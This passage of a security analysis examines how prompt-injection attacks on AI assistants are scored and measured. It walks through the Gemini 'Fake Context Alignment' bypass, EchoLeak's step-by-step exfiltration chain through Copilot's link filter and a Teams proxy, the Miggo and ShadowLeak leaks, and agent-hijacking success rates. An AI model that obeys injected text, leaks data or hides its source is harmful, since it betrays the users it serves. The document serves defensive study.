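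Controlling appliances was harder. When Yair tried delayed tool invocation again, Gemini refused every time. But he noticed that the window opened if Gemini first asked the user whether to open it and the user said yes. He inferred that a security check compared the user's answer with Gemini's last output to see whether the "yes" made sense as permission.

He had Gemini ask for permission in a way the user would not understand or hear. In one version, Gemini asked in a language the victim didn't speak, then added a harmless question in English. In another, the request appeared on the screen as the text of a link, which Gemini doesn't read aloud. A driver would hear only a question such as whether they were still there and answer yes, giving the security check an answthat matched the request.

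Yair called this method Fake Context Alignment and used it to regain almost all the effects of the earlier attacks, including the windows and the Zoom stream. For Zoom, he also had to get past a new check on web addresses. Gemini would open a site that Google's Safe Browsing service classified as safe, then follow a redirect from that site to Zoom without asking. He simulated the redirect on the test device and never changed the real website.

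He also got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task to read out the user's recent messages. Both attacks had failed in the earlier research.

Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had stopped these attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence criminals used the method, and that users had nothing to install because Google made the fix on its servers.

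### Scoring the bypass

Yair's attack can be scored on the original scale. It needed ordinary equipment (3) and could start at any time (3). He worked by trial and error from outside, without Google's design documents, and an attacker would need only a way to message the victim (2). A 2 for expertise seems fair. Paganini (2026), in *Fake Context Alignment*, writes that Yair spent months on the work, so preparation time scores 0. The user has to ask for their notifications and answer a question, both of which are common (2). The scores total 12 and average 2.0, which counts as "likely". A likely threat with a critical impact is a very high risk.

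A stricter analyst might give 1 for expertise, since Yair knew the system unusually well, and 1 for user interaction, since the attack works best on someone using the voice assistant without looking at the screen. The average would still be 1.67, and the risk would still be high.

Preparation time is a poor guide here because only the first attacker needs it. Someone who copied a working message before Google fixed the vulnerability could have been ready within a day. With that shorter preparation time, the average on the first set of scores returns to 2.5, its value before Google changed anything.

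Nassi and colleagues expected a bypass to need a computing cluster and inside knowledge, but the actual bypass needed a phone, patience and a good guess about how a check worked. This counts against their assumptions about the attacker. It does not strictly disprove their residual scores, because Google had not installed the same defences they had scored.

The researchers' proposals also differ in how well they would withstand an attack. Asking the user to confirm an action fails if the attacker can disguise the question. Another version of their control-flow proposal forbids the assistant to start any other agent once it has read outside content. If ordinary code enforced that rule, an attacker could not bypass it by tricking the user into saying "yes". The rule would make the assistant less convenient, because a user who had just listened to their messages could not ask it to turn on the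 lights in the same session.

### A harmless tool that leaked meetings

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a different attack that also used a calendar invitation. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), the invitation's description contained instructions in plain language. When the user asked Gemini about their schedule, it summarised the day's private meetings and put the summary in the description of a new event, while giving the user a harmless answer. In many companies' calendars, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

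Android Authority reports that Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, told BleepingComputer the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach research. Google has since blocked the attack.

This attack also exposes a gap in the impact scores. Nassi and colleagues rated the impact of an attacker adding calendar events as minor because the victim would at worst miss a meeting or turn up for one that didn't exist. They rated the theft of meeting details as severe, but treated it as a separate threat that used the web browser. Miggo's attack stole meeting details by adding an event. With a severe impact rating, a "very likely" attack through the calendar tool would have been a very high risk instead of a medium one.

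The mistake is easy to make because the tool does what its name suggests. Its worst case depends on who else can read the calendar, which is determined by each company's account settings, not by Gemini.

### Scoring paths instead of threats

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) score whole routes of attack, using the example of a healthcare assistant that can access patients' records. They start with an attacker's goal, such as leaking those records, and draw a tree of the ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that must all succeed, sometimes in a fixed order. To leak a record, the attacker might first have to control what enters the prompt, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then inject instructions.

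Nagaraja and Bahsi assign the impact to the goal at the top of the tree. They score the steps below it with the exploitability part of CVSS, the software industry's standard scale for the severity of single vulnerabilities, and combine the scores along each path. They then attach defences to particular steps, estimate how much harder each defence makes its step, and compare sets of defences by cost. This method handles one fault of the Gemini scoring better, because a tree can represent conditions that an attacker must meet together. Analysts still have to judge how much a guardrail helps, and they supply their own assumptions where no catalogued vulnerability resembles an attack on a language model.

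Attack trees also show where paths share a step. In the healthcare case, Nagaraja and Bahsi found that many threats ran through a few common points, where one defence could weaken several paths. Similarly, nearly all the Gemini attacks begin when malicious text enters the assistant's context, and only then branch into different actions, such as opening windows, launching Zoom or stealing email.

A defence at that shared point protects against all of the attacks, which makes a content classifier attractive. But if the defence fails, the attacks are likely to become possible again together, as almost all of them did in Yair's tests. Fourteen separate table entries, each marked "unlikely", don't show this dependence. An organisation that adds up its residual risks should treat them as one event with many possible consequences, and ask how likely somebody is to get past the first step.

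## A data leak without a click: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using her email, files, internal sites and Teams chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found that a stranger could make Copilot send company data to an outside server by emailing her. Aim called the attack EchoLeak. It began, like the Gemini attacks, with hostile text entering the model's context. But Microsoft had put several defences between that point and the outside world, and Aim got past all of them.

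SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft about the flaw immediately and withheld the details until there was a fix. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists no exploitation and says customers don't need to do anything.

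The attack was "zero-click" in that the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, but it worked only if she asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's account of the attack chain, which ran through five components.

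The first was retrieval. Before Copilot answers, it searches the employee's data for relevant material. It would rarely retrieve an email on one subject, so Aim sent a long email with many sections, each headed as a guide to something employees ask about, such as leave or onboarding. Every section contained the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

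A classifier was then supposed to keep the email from reaching the model. Aim addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let them through.

The model then followed the email's instructions to pick the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. The attacker had also instructed the email's "recipient" not to refer to the email, so the answer did not reveal it as the source.

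Copilot could not send mail, so data could leave only through its written answer. Microsoft's code stripped links to outside sites from answers, but it recognised only the usual form of link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It missed another form, which puts the address on a separate line. The employee would still have had to click a link, so Aim used the same form for an image, which a browser loads automatically.

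The last barrier was the Content-Security-Policy of Copilot's page, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list. Aim went through the permitted sites and found a SharePoint service that would fetch any outside address, but only for someone who had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams then requested a URL on the attacker's server that contained the secret.

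The link filter and the Teams service had ordinary software faults. A programmer can reproduce either fault without Copilot's model, by giving the filter a link or the service an address, and can test a repair the same way. The classifier and the model are fuzzy components, so Microsoft could make them harder to fool but could not prove them fixed. Retrieval is harder to classify because the search worked as intended, and the weakness was the decision to put strangers' emails in the same context as internal documents.

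In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public accounts, Reddy and Gujral (2025) consider which defences would have helped. They ran no experiments, so their table of results is theoretical. In it, a strict list of permitted image sources stops the automatic leak, but labelling outside text as untrusted does not. Elsewhere they write that a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak. However, their example is a pair of tags with an instruction to ignore commands between them, which still relies on the model that the attacker is trying to fool.

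### Why the fault has two scores

Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) on the CVSS severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, rated it 7.5 (high). GCVE (2025), a public database, lists both ratings.

Microsoft and NVD agree on six of the base score's eight inputs. The attack works over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or user interaction. The loss of confidentiality is high, and there is no loss of availability. Microsoft also recorded a low loss of integrity and a change of scope, which means that the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/10/2025* (2025) rejects both ratings because its analysts found no effect on integrity and no security boundary that the attack crossed.

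Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* works through the same combination of inputs that NVD chose. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89, for both raters. NVD's impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and the sum rounds up to 7.5. Microsoft's low integrity loss raises the 0.56 to 0.657. For a change of scope, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* use a different impact formula, which gives 4.72, and multiply the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08, which brings Microsoft's score to 9.3. The change of scope alone would raise NVD's score to 8.6, so it accounts for more than half of the gap between the two scores.

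The disagreement over scope is only partly about AI. NVD lists twelve Microsoft vulnerabilities, including EchoLeak, for which Microsoft claimed a change of scope, and it rejected all twelve claims in the same words. CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733* says that, under the standard, the harm must cross a trust boundary into a component managed by a different security authority. Microsoft can argue that the fault was in Copilot while the stolen data came from mailboxes and file stores. But Copilot already had permission to read those stores on the employee's behalf, which supports NVD's position.

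The most important boundary was between a stranger's email and the company's documents, but the model read both in one sequence of text. Ravia calls crossing this boundary an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. CVSS scoring requires identifying the affected component and who manages it, and there is no good way to do that within a prompt.

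As for integrity, Microsoft's record gives no reason for the low rating. It may reflect the fact that the attacker altered Copilot's answer.

### Inputs that take success for granted

CVSS has no input for how often an attack works; the closest is attack complexity. *CVSS course*, a set of study notes, uses the standard's wording to explain that low complexity means the attacker "can expect repeatable success". Microsoft and NVD both rated EchoLeak's complexity "low", but nobody has published a success rate for it. If retrieving the attacker's text, getting it past the classifier and getting the model to follow its instructions each succeeded 80% of the time, independently of one another, the whole attack would work about half the time.

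"No user interaction" is also open to question, since the employee had to ask Copilot something. The Gemini researchers had a middle score for a common request of this kind. CVSS 3.1 offers only "none" and "required". Changing either input moves the result a long way:

| Inputs | Microsoft's version | NVD's version |
|---|---:|---:|
| As published | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| High complexity | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| User interaction required | 8.2 | 6.5 |
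| Both changes | 6.9 | 5.3 |

If Microsoft had rated the attack complexity high, its score would have matched the one NVD published, but "high" isn't necessarily the right choice. An attacker who emails a thousand employees loses little if the attack fails on half of them, so a lower score would make their company seem safer than it is. The complexity rating has only two settings, so it can't show that an attack is unreliable against each employee but still dangerous to the company.

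The impact inputs are also conditional, as they describe what follows a successful exploit. For a high loss of confidentiality, the model had to select something valuable and copy it correctly, because a made-up password would be worthless to the attacker. The standard's *User Guide* tells analysts to assume any reasonable configuration that the attack needs. This makes sense for a setting that stays on once an administrator chooses it, but a model may follow an email's instructions in one run and not in the next.

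FIRST, the nonprofit that maintains CVSS, describes the base inputs as qualities that are constant over time and across users' environments. But a supplier can replace a model overnight, and what Copilot could leak depended on what each employee could read. CVSS has optional inputs for changes over time and for a particular customer's environment. The inputs for time record whether exploit code and a fix exist, but not how often the exploit works.

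Ordinary software raises a milder form of the problem. Sysdig, a security vendor, gives the example of Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that counted as low complexity even though an attacker could exploit it only by winning a race between two operations. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* explains that version 4.0 splits the old complexity input in two, with a separate entry for conditions that the attack requires. An analyst could use that entry to flag an unreliable model, but it would not distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that works once in a thousand tries.

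A separate measure, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. GCVE shows 7.17% for EchoLeak, which is strange because Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability on its own servers before announcing it.

### What a vendor agrees to call a vulnerability

A score matters only once the vendor accepts that a report describes a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a classification for faults in AI products, which rates prompt injection by its effect. If an attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, the flaw is critical if the user doesn't have to do anything and important if the user has to act, for example by clicking. If the attacker can only influence the output, the flaw is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately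 under its responsible-AI principles. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope.

EchoLeak's severity rating in this table rose as Aim developed the attack. The version that required the user to click a link would have been rated important. Using an image instead removed the need for a click and made it critical.

Microsoft's classification sets a reliability threshold only for attacks that infer something about the training data from the model's answers. These count only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident of the result. Microsoft sets no such threshold for prompt injection, although it says ease of exploitation affects the severity.

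There is a good case for leaving out misbehaviour that crosses no trust boundary. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into insulting him in his own session has gained no access and harmed nobody else. A security team needs reports it can reproduce, assign to an engineer and close, but it could receive endless variations of such transcripts. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* similarly argues that CVSS suits many security findings in AI products, while safety findings need criteria specific to the customer. Intigriti runs bug-bounty programmes, so it sees both kinds of report.

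But Microsoft's third category covers more than users manipulating their own chatbots. Suppose a stranger's email makes Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. No data leaves the company and Copilot performs no privileged action, but the employee may send money to a thief. The email has crossed a trust boundary, and by the table's wording it has only influenced the output. The false message from a manager in Yair's attack on Gemini would fall into the same category.

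Dismissing such reports also means waiting for somebody to find the rest of the chain. If Aim had stopped after getting an email past the classifier and changing Copilot's answer, its finding would have counted as a content-related issue. The same weakness became critical when Aim found a way to get data out through Teams. It would be better to classify reports by whether one person's text reached another person's session. Insults that users provoke themselves would still be excluded, but an outsider's control over another person's answers would count as a security fault, even if its severity stayed low until someone proved a worse effect.

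### What a test or an analysis would have found before release

According to NetSPI, a testing firm that worked with Microsoft, Microsoft had its own categories of AI vulnerability but no established standard for testing its products against them. A scan with stock jailbreaks would probably have missed EchoLeak because the email read like ordinary office guidance. A human tester could have found it, as Aim did from outside Microsoft.

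A paid test has a deadline, however, and Aim's account shows several points at which a tester might have stopped. Once the link filter had failed, the tester would have had a working leak that needed a click. When the image failed to load, they could reasonably have concluded that the browser's list had blocked the leak. They might also have stopped at the SharePoint route, because it needed an unlikely invitation. A report written at any of these points would have been accurate but would have rated the danger too low.

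In the worst-case method, the analyst starts from the model and ignores the classifier. The analyst assumes that the attacker controls Copilot's answer and wants anything Copilot can read for this employee, including mail, files and Teams chats. A browser displaying a hostile answer loads its images, so protecting the company's secrets depends on the link filter and the list of permitted sites.

That list had nearly thirty entries, some of which covered every address under a domain such as SharePoint's, where outsiders can set up sites. An analyst who assumed that every permitted address was safe would have concluded that no data could get out. A more careful analyst would have asked whether any permitted address forwards requests elsewhere. Copilot's design documents might not contain the answer, but a tester could find it with a fairly small test, by sending requests to the permitted services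 without writing any prompts.

### Closing the chain and closing the class

Ravia says that Aim reported several chains and that the published one was the main example. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft has since begun to strip the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of an option to keep outside emails out of Copilot's reach in some contexts. Stripping links blocks one route for leaking data. Excluding outside emails would remove the source of the attack, but Copilot could no longer answer questions about a customer's message.

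Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, and attributes all of these attacks to the combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Ravia wants guardrails that check for the scope violation itself, such as an email from outside that refers to information beyond its own contents. His company sells such guardrails. They would catch more attacks than a filter for one kind of link, but a reworded attack could still get past them.

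In October 2025, Microsoft disclosed another flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same severity score as EchoLeak, 9.3, with all eight inputs to the score identical. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced one more in June 2026. The advisories describe each flaw in a single sentence, so readers can't tell whether these were new ways around the EchoLeak fixes or unrelated mistakes.

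*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, the clearest parallel to EchoLeak in a competitor's product. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained them. Researchers reported the attack in June 2025, the same month as Microsoft's advisory, and it was fixed in early August. The request came from the service's own machines rather than the user's browser, so a list of permitted images in the browser would not have stopped it, and an employer monitoring its own computers could have missed the leak.

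## Attack rates and repeated attempts: the US agent-hijacking test and developers' current reports

The researchers who attacked Comet, Gemini and Copilot showed that their attacks could work, but they didn't publish how often. Measuring a success rate requires running many attacks under the same conditions and judging every result the same way. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, did this in January 2025 for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the post about the test, defines "agent hijacking" as an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its test was an early demonstration of how far a success rate can rise when attackers write new attacks or repeat the same ones.

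### A simulated office to attack

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich. It simulates a bank, a travel-booking service, a team's Slack channels, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud files. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a user's request, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server.

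The attack text goes where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, ordinary code then inspects the simulated world to check whether the harmful action took place, for example whether money left the account. The agent's report of its actions does not affect the result.

CAISI's staff spent several days repairing faults in AgentDojo and adding kinds of harm it had left out. They gave the agent a command line on a simulated computer and tried to make it download and run a stranger's program. They also tried to make it send out all the user's cloud files, and to email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. All three attacks frequently worked.

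The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model was among the most resistant in AgentDojo's results and withstood the known attacks much better than the previous version.

### New attacks for an improved model

AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack hijacked the new model in 11% of cases. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

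The attacks also worked in the bank, the travel service and Slack, although the red teamers had written them for the workspace. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the system they are attacking.

The model and its tools were the same in both measurements, so the 11% depended on how weak the attacks were as well as how well the model resisted them. *AgentDojo* describes its own attacks as relatively simple. They could show that the new Claude was better than the old one, but they were a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The 81% also reflects only what one team found, and another team might have found a stronger attack.

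### One average for five kinds of harm

CAISI next looked at five injection tasks separately. In the first four, the agent had to send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious script, forward a two-factor login code, or send tailored phishing emails to the people the user was meeting that day. The fifth was a long extortion scheme in which the agent had to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and write the user a ransom demand.

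The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. The malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the computer, often worked. Large-scale data theft worked less often, although a single success would do great damage.

An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the extortion. It also depends on what the testers put on the list, as does the 73% in the Gemini analysis. A client needs a separate rate for each harm, with an estimate of how severe that harm would be.

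### The same attack, 25 times

AgentDojo normally tries each attack once. CAISI repeated each of the five attacks 25 times and counted how often at least one attempt worked. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The usual formula for repeated tries is short. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

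1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For an attack that works 2% of the time, this gives 18% after 10 tries and 87% after 100.

However, the formula is far off for CAISI's figures. At 57% per try, the chance that 25 independent tries all fail is about one in 1.5 billion, yet all 25 failed in a fifth of the cases. The 57% is an average over attacks of unequal strength, but the formula treats them as equally strong.

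In an extreme case, 2% of attacks always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is 2%, and it stays at 2% after 100 tries because repeating an attack never changes its result. In a milder case, half the attacks work 4% of the time and the other half never work. The average for a single try is again 2%, but after 100 tries, 49% of the attacks have worked at least once, well below the formula's 87%.

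The error always goes in this direction because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* climbs steeply while *p* is small and flattens as *p* approaches 1, since more tries add little to an attack that already works most of the time. For a curve of that shape, the average of the results can't exceed the result for the average (Jensen's inequality). When *p* is an average, the formula gives an upper bound, which is exact only if all the attacks are equally strong.

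Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack rates from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking AI systems. VentureBeat reports rates from Anthropic's February 2026 document on Claude Opus 4.6, for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and has no added safeguards.

| Model | Success in one try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
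|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five AgentDojo tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is fairly close at ten tries but badly wrong at a hundred. By then, most of the easily broken cases had already failed, leaving those that were hard to break.

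This correction offers limited reassurance because it applies only when the attacker keeps sending the same text. In the extreme case above, an attacker who draws a new attack at random each time has a 2% chance per draw of picking one that always works, and after 100 draws the chance of success is 87% again. Changing the text helps unless the target resists every attack the attacker has. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula, because *p* rises from one try to the next. The automated attacker in the BrowseSafe++ tests revised its injections in this way.

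The model's temperature setting also affects how much repeated attempts help an attacker. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models on AgentDojo at "temperature zero", where a model always picks the most probable token. Repeating an attack at that setting mostly repeats the first outcome, so running it 25 times may reveal little more than running it once. The deployed product may use a higher temperature, in which case repetition would help the attacker.

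### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the testers of the shop's refund assistant send it 300 malicious emails and none works. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the testers can report with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. When *n* attempts all fail and *n* is large, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

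At a rate of 1%, ten of every thousand malicious emails would still get through. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million tries with no successful attack.

The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Running one email 300 times tests only that email. Trying 300 different emails once each estimates the average success rate for the collection they came from, but an attacker doesn't have to use an average email. If one variant in a collection of 1,000 always works and the rest never do, testers who pick 300 at random have a 70% chance of missing it. They would then be correct to report an average rate below 1%, since it is 0.1%, but an attacker who found the working variant would succeed every time.

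### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Nobody can run three million careful tests on every new model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to extrapolate from small tests instead. Most of them work at Anthropic.

A model's output varies between runs, so the model may refuse a question 499 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this by sampling many answers, or calculate it for one specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

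If the *n* queries in a deployment have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This is the formula for repeated tries, except that the probabilities need not be equal. Much of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous queries, so the researchers need to know how dangerous the worst query becomes as *n* grows.

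Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods, predicts that for many kinds of distribution, a plot of the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score against that score will be nearly straight at the high end. They fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

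In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The following example uses invented figures and only two points, while the real method uses ten. In the first version, the tester measures −ln *p* as 8 for the worst query in a hundred and 4 for the worst in a thousand, so each further tenfold increase halves it. In the second version, the measurement at a thousand is 5 rather than 4.

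| Worst query in | Version 1: −ln *p* | Version 1: *p* | Version 2: −ln *p* | Version 2: *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% | 3.1 | 4.4% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 36.8% | 2.0 | 14.2% |

In both versions, a test of a thousand queries with one answer each would probably have shown no failure, yet the forecast still gives warning of a serious one. But a modest change in one measurement cuts the final forecast from 37% to 14%. Jones and colleagues list this sensitivity to the choice of test set as a limitation.

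They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst among 90,000.

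The average error was larger than these shares suggest, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Those misses involve very small probabilities, since the average absolute difference between forecast and truth was always less than 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the highest, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the researchers' method, and underestimating is the worse mistake in a safety forecast.

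Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment, based on 1,000 queries, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure, because many small probabilities add up.

The experiments covered dangerous substances and multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, but not prompt injection. The researchers assumed that queries in deployment resemble those in the test and that attackers don't adjust to the model. An attacker who studies the model breaks both assumptions, and CAISI's red teamers raised the rate from 11% to 81% by doing so. A forecast based on AgentDojo's original attacks would have covered only more of the same weak attacks. The method is better suited to accidents in ordinary use, or to many careless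 attackers who copy from one another.

Sampling hundreds of answers to every query also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to estimate the probability that a single query produces harmful behaviour using less compute. The researchers steer a model towards the behaviour so that it appears more often, then correct the count for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator, whose results could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Neither method removes the assumption about who sends the queries.

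### Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports four kinds of test. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts.

The first test uses 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan collected in a public competition and that worked on several models. Against Opus 5 with no added safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one try and 2.0% of the time with 15 tries. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

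In the coding test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan got 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of tries and broke 13 scenarios at least once. When probes checked what tools returned and flagged suspected injections before the model acted, the attacker succeeded in 0.18% of tries and broke four scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier models, and Anthropic then used it against Opus 5. CAISI's experience suggests that an attacker trained on Opus 5 could do better, perhaps much better.

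For computer use, in which the model operates a screen directly, the attacker again had 200 tries at each scenario. It succeeded in 0.54% of tries without safeguards and 0.25% with probes. By the formula for repeated tries, a 0.54% success rate gives a 66% chance of breaking each scenario, so the attacker would be expected to break about nine of the 14, but it broke only one. All of its successes, about 15 in 2,800 tries, therefore came in that scenario, where its success rate was 7.5%. The published average of 0.54% is far too high for the other 13 scenarios and far too low for that one. Against a deployment resembling that one, an attacker with 30 tries would have about a 90% chance of getting through.

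In the browser test, professional red teamers got ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. No attack succeeded with "auto mode", which supplements the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took that zero as a sign of a possible solution, but the rule of three supports a more cautious reading. If the 1,290 tries, ten at each of 129 scenarios, were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.23%. But tries at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Without safeguards, the successes fell in 11 scenarios, with about four successful tries in each. Counting scenarios is safer, and zero out of 129 gives an upper limit of 2.3% for the share of such scenarios that ten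 tries would break. With auto mode on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in one scenario, and the difference between one and zero could easily be chance.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking particular cases.

Anthropic says that the probes and the classifier fail independently, because one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. An attack does have to get past both, but their failures are statistically independent only if getting past the first doesn't change the chance of getting past the second. An email that looks like an ordinary office request may be hard for both to recognise as an attack. A test in which no attack succeeded can't show whether this happens.

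The two browser figures also leave out a common configuration, in which probes run but auto mode is off. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs with probes. Anthropic reports one rate for the model without safeguards, which no customer of that product uses, and another for its strongest protection. A customer who leaves auto mode off has protection somewhere between the two.

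In the card, Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection if they try repeatedly. The risk of detection is a convincing argument for a company that watches its logs. The argument about attackers' knowledge is weaker for a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on a private copy. An experiment by OpenAI shows how well such practice can work.

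### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described a language model that OpenAI had trained to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and its developers reward those that work.

OpenAI's attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which plays out how the browser agent would react. The attacker gets back the agent's actions and full reasoning, revises the text and repeats the process before settling on a final version. Outsiders never see that reasoning, so OpenAI expects its attacker to find weaknesses before they do. In one attack it found, the user has a malicious email in their inbox and asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the email and sends the chief executive a resignation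 letter in the user's name.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It published no attack success rate for the old version or the new one, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports results for a stronger successor, GPT-Red, which was trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their task, so each side had to keep improving. In a copy of a public test arena, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

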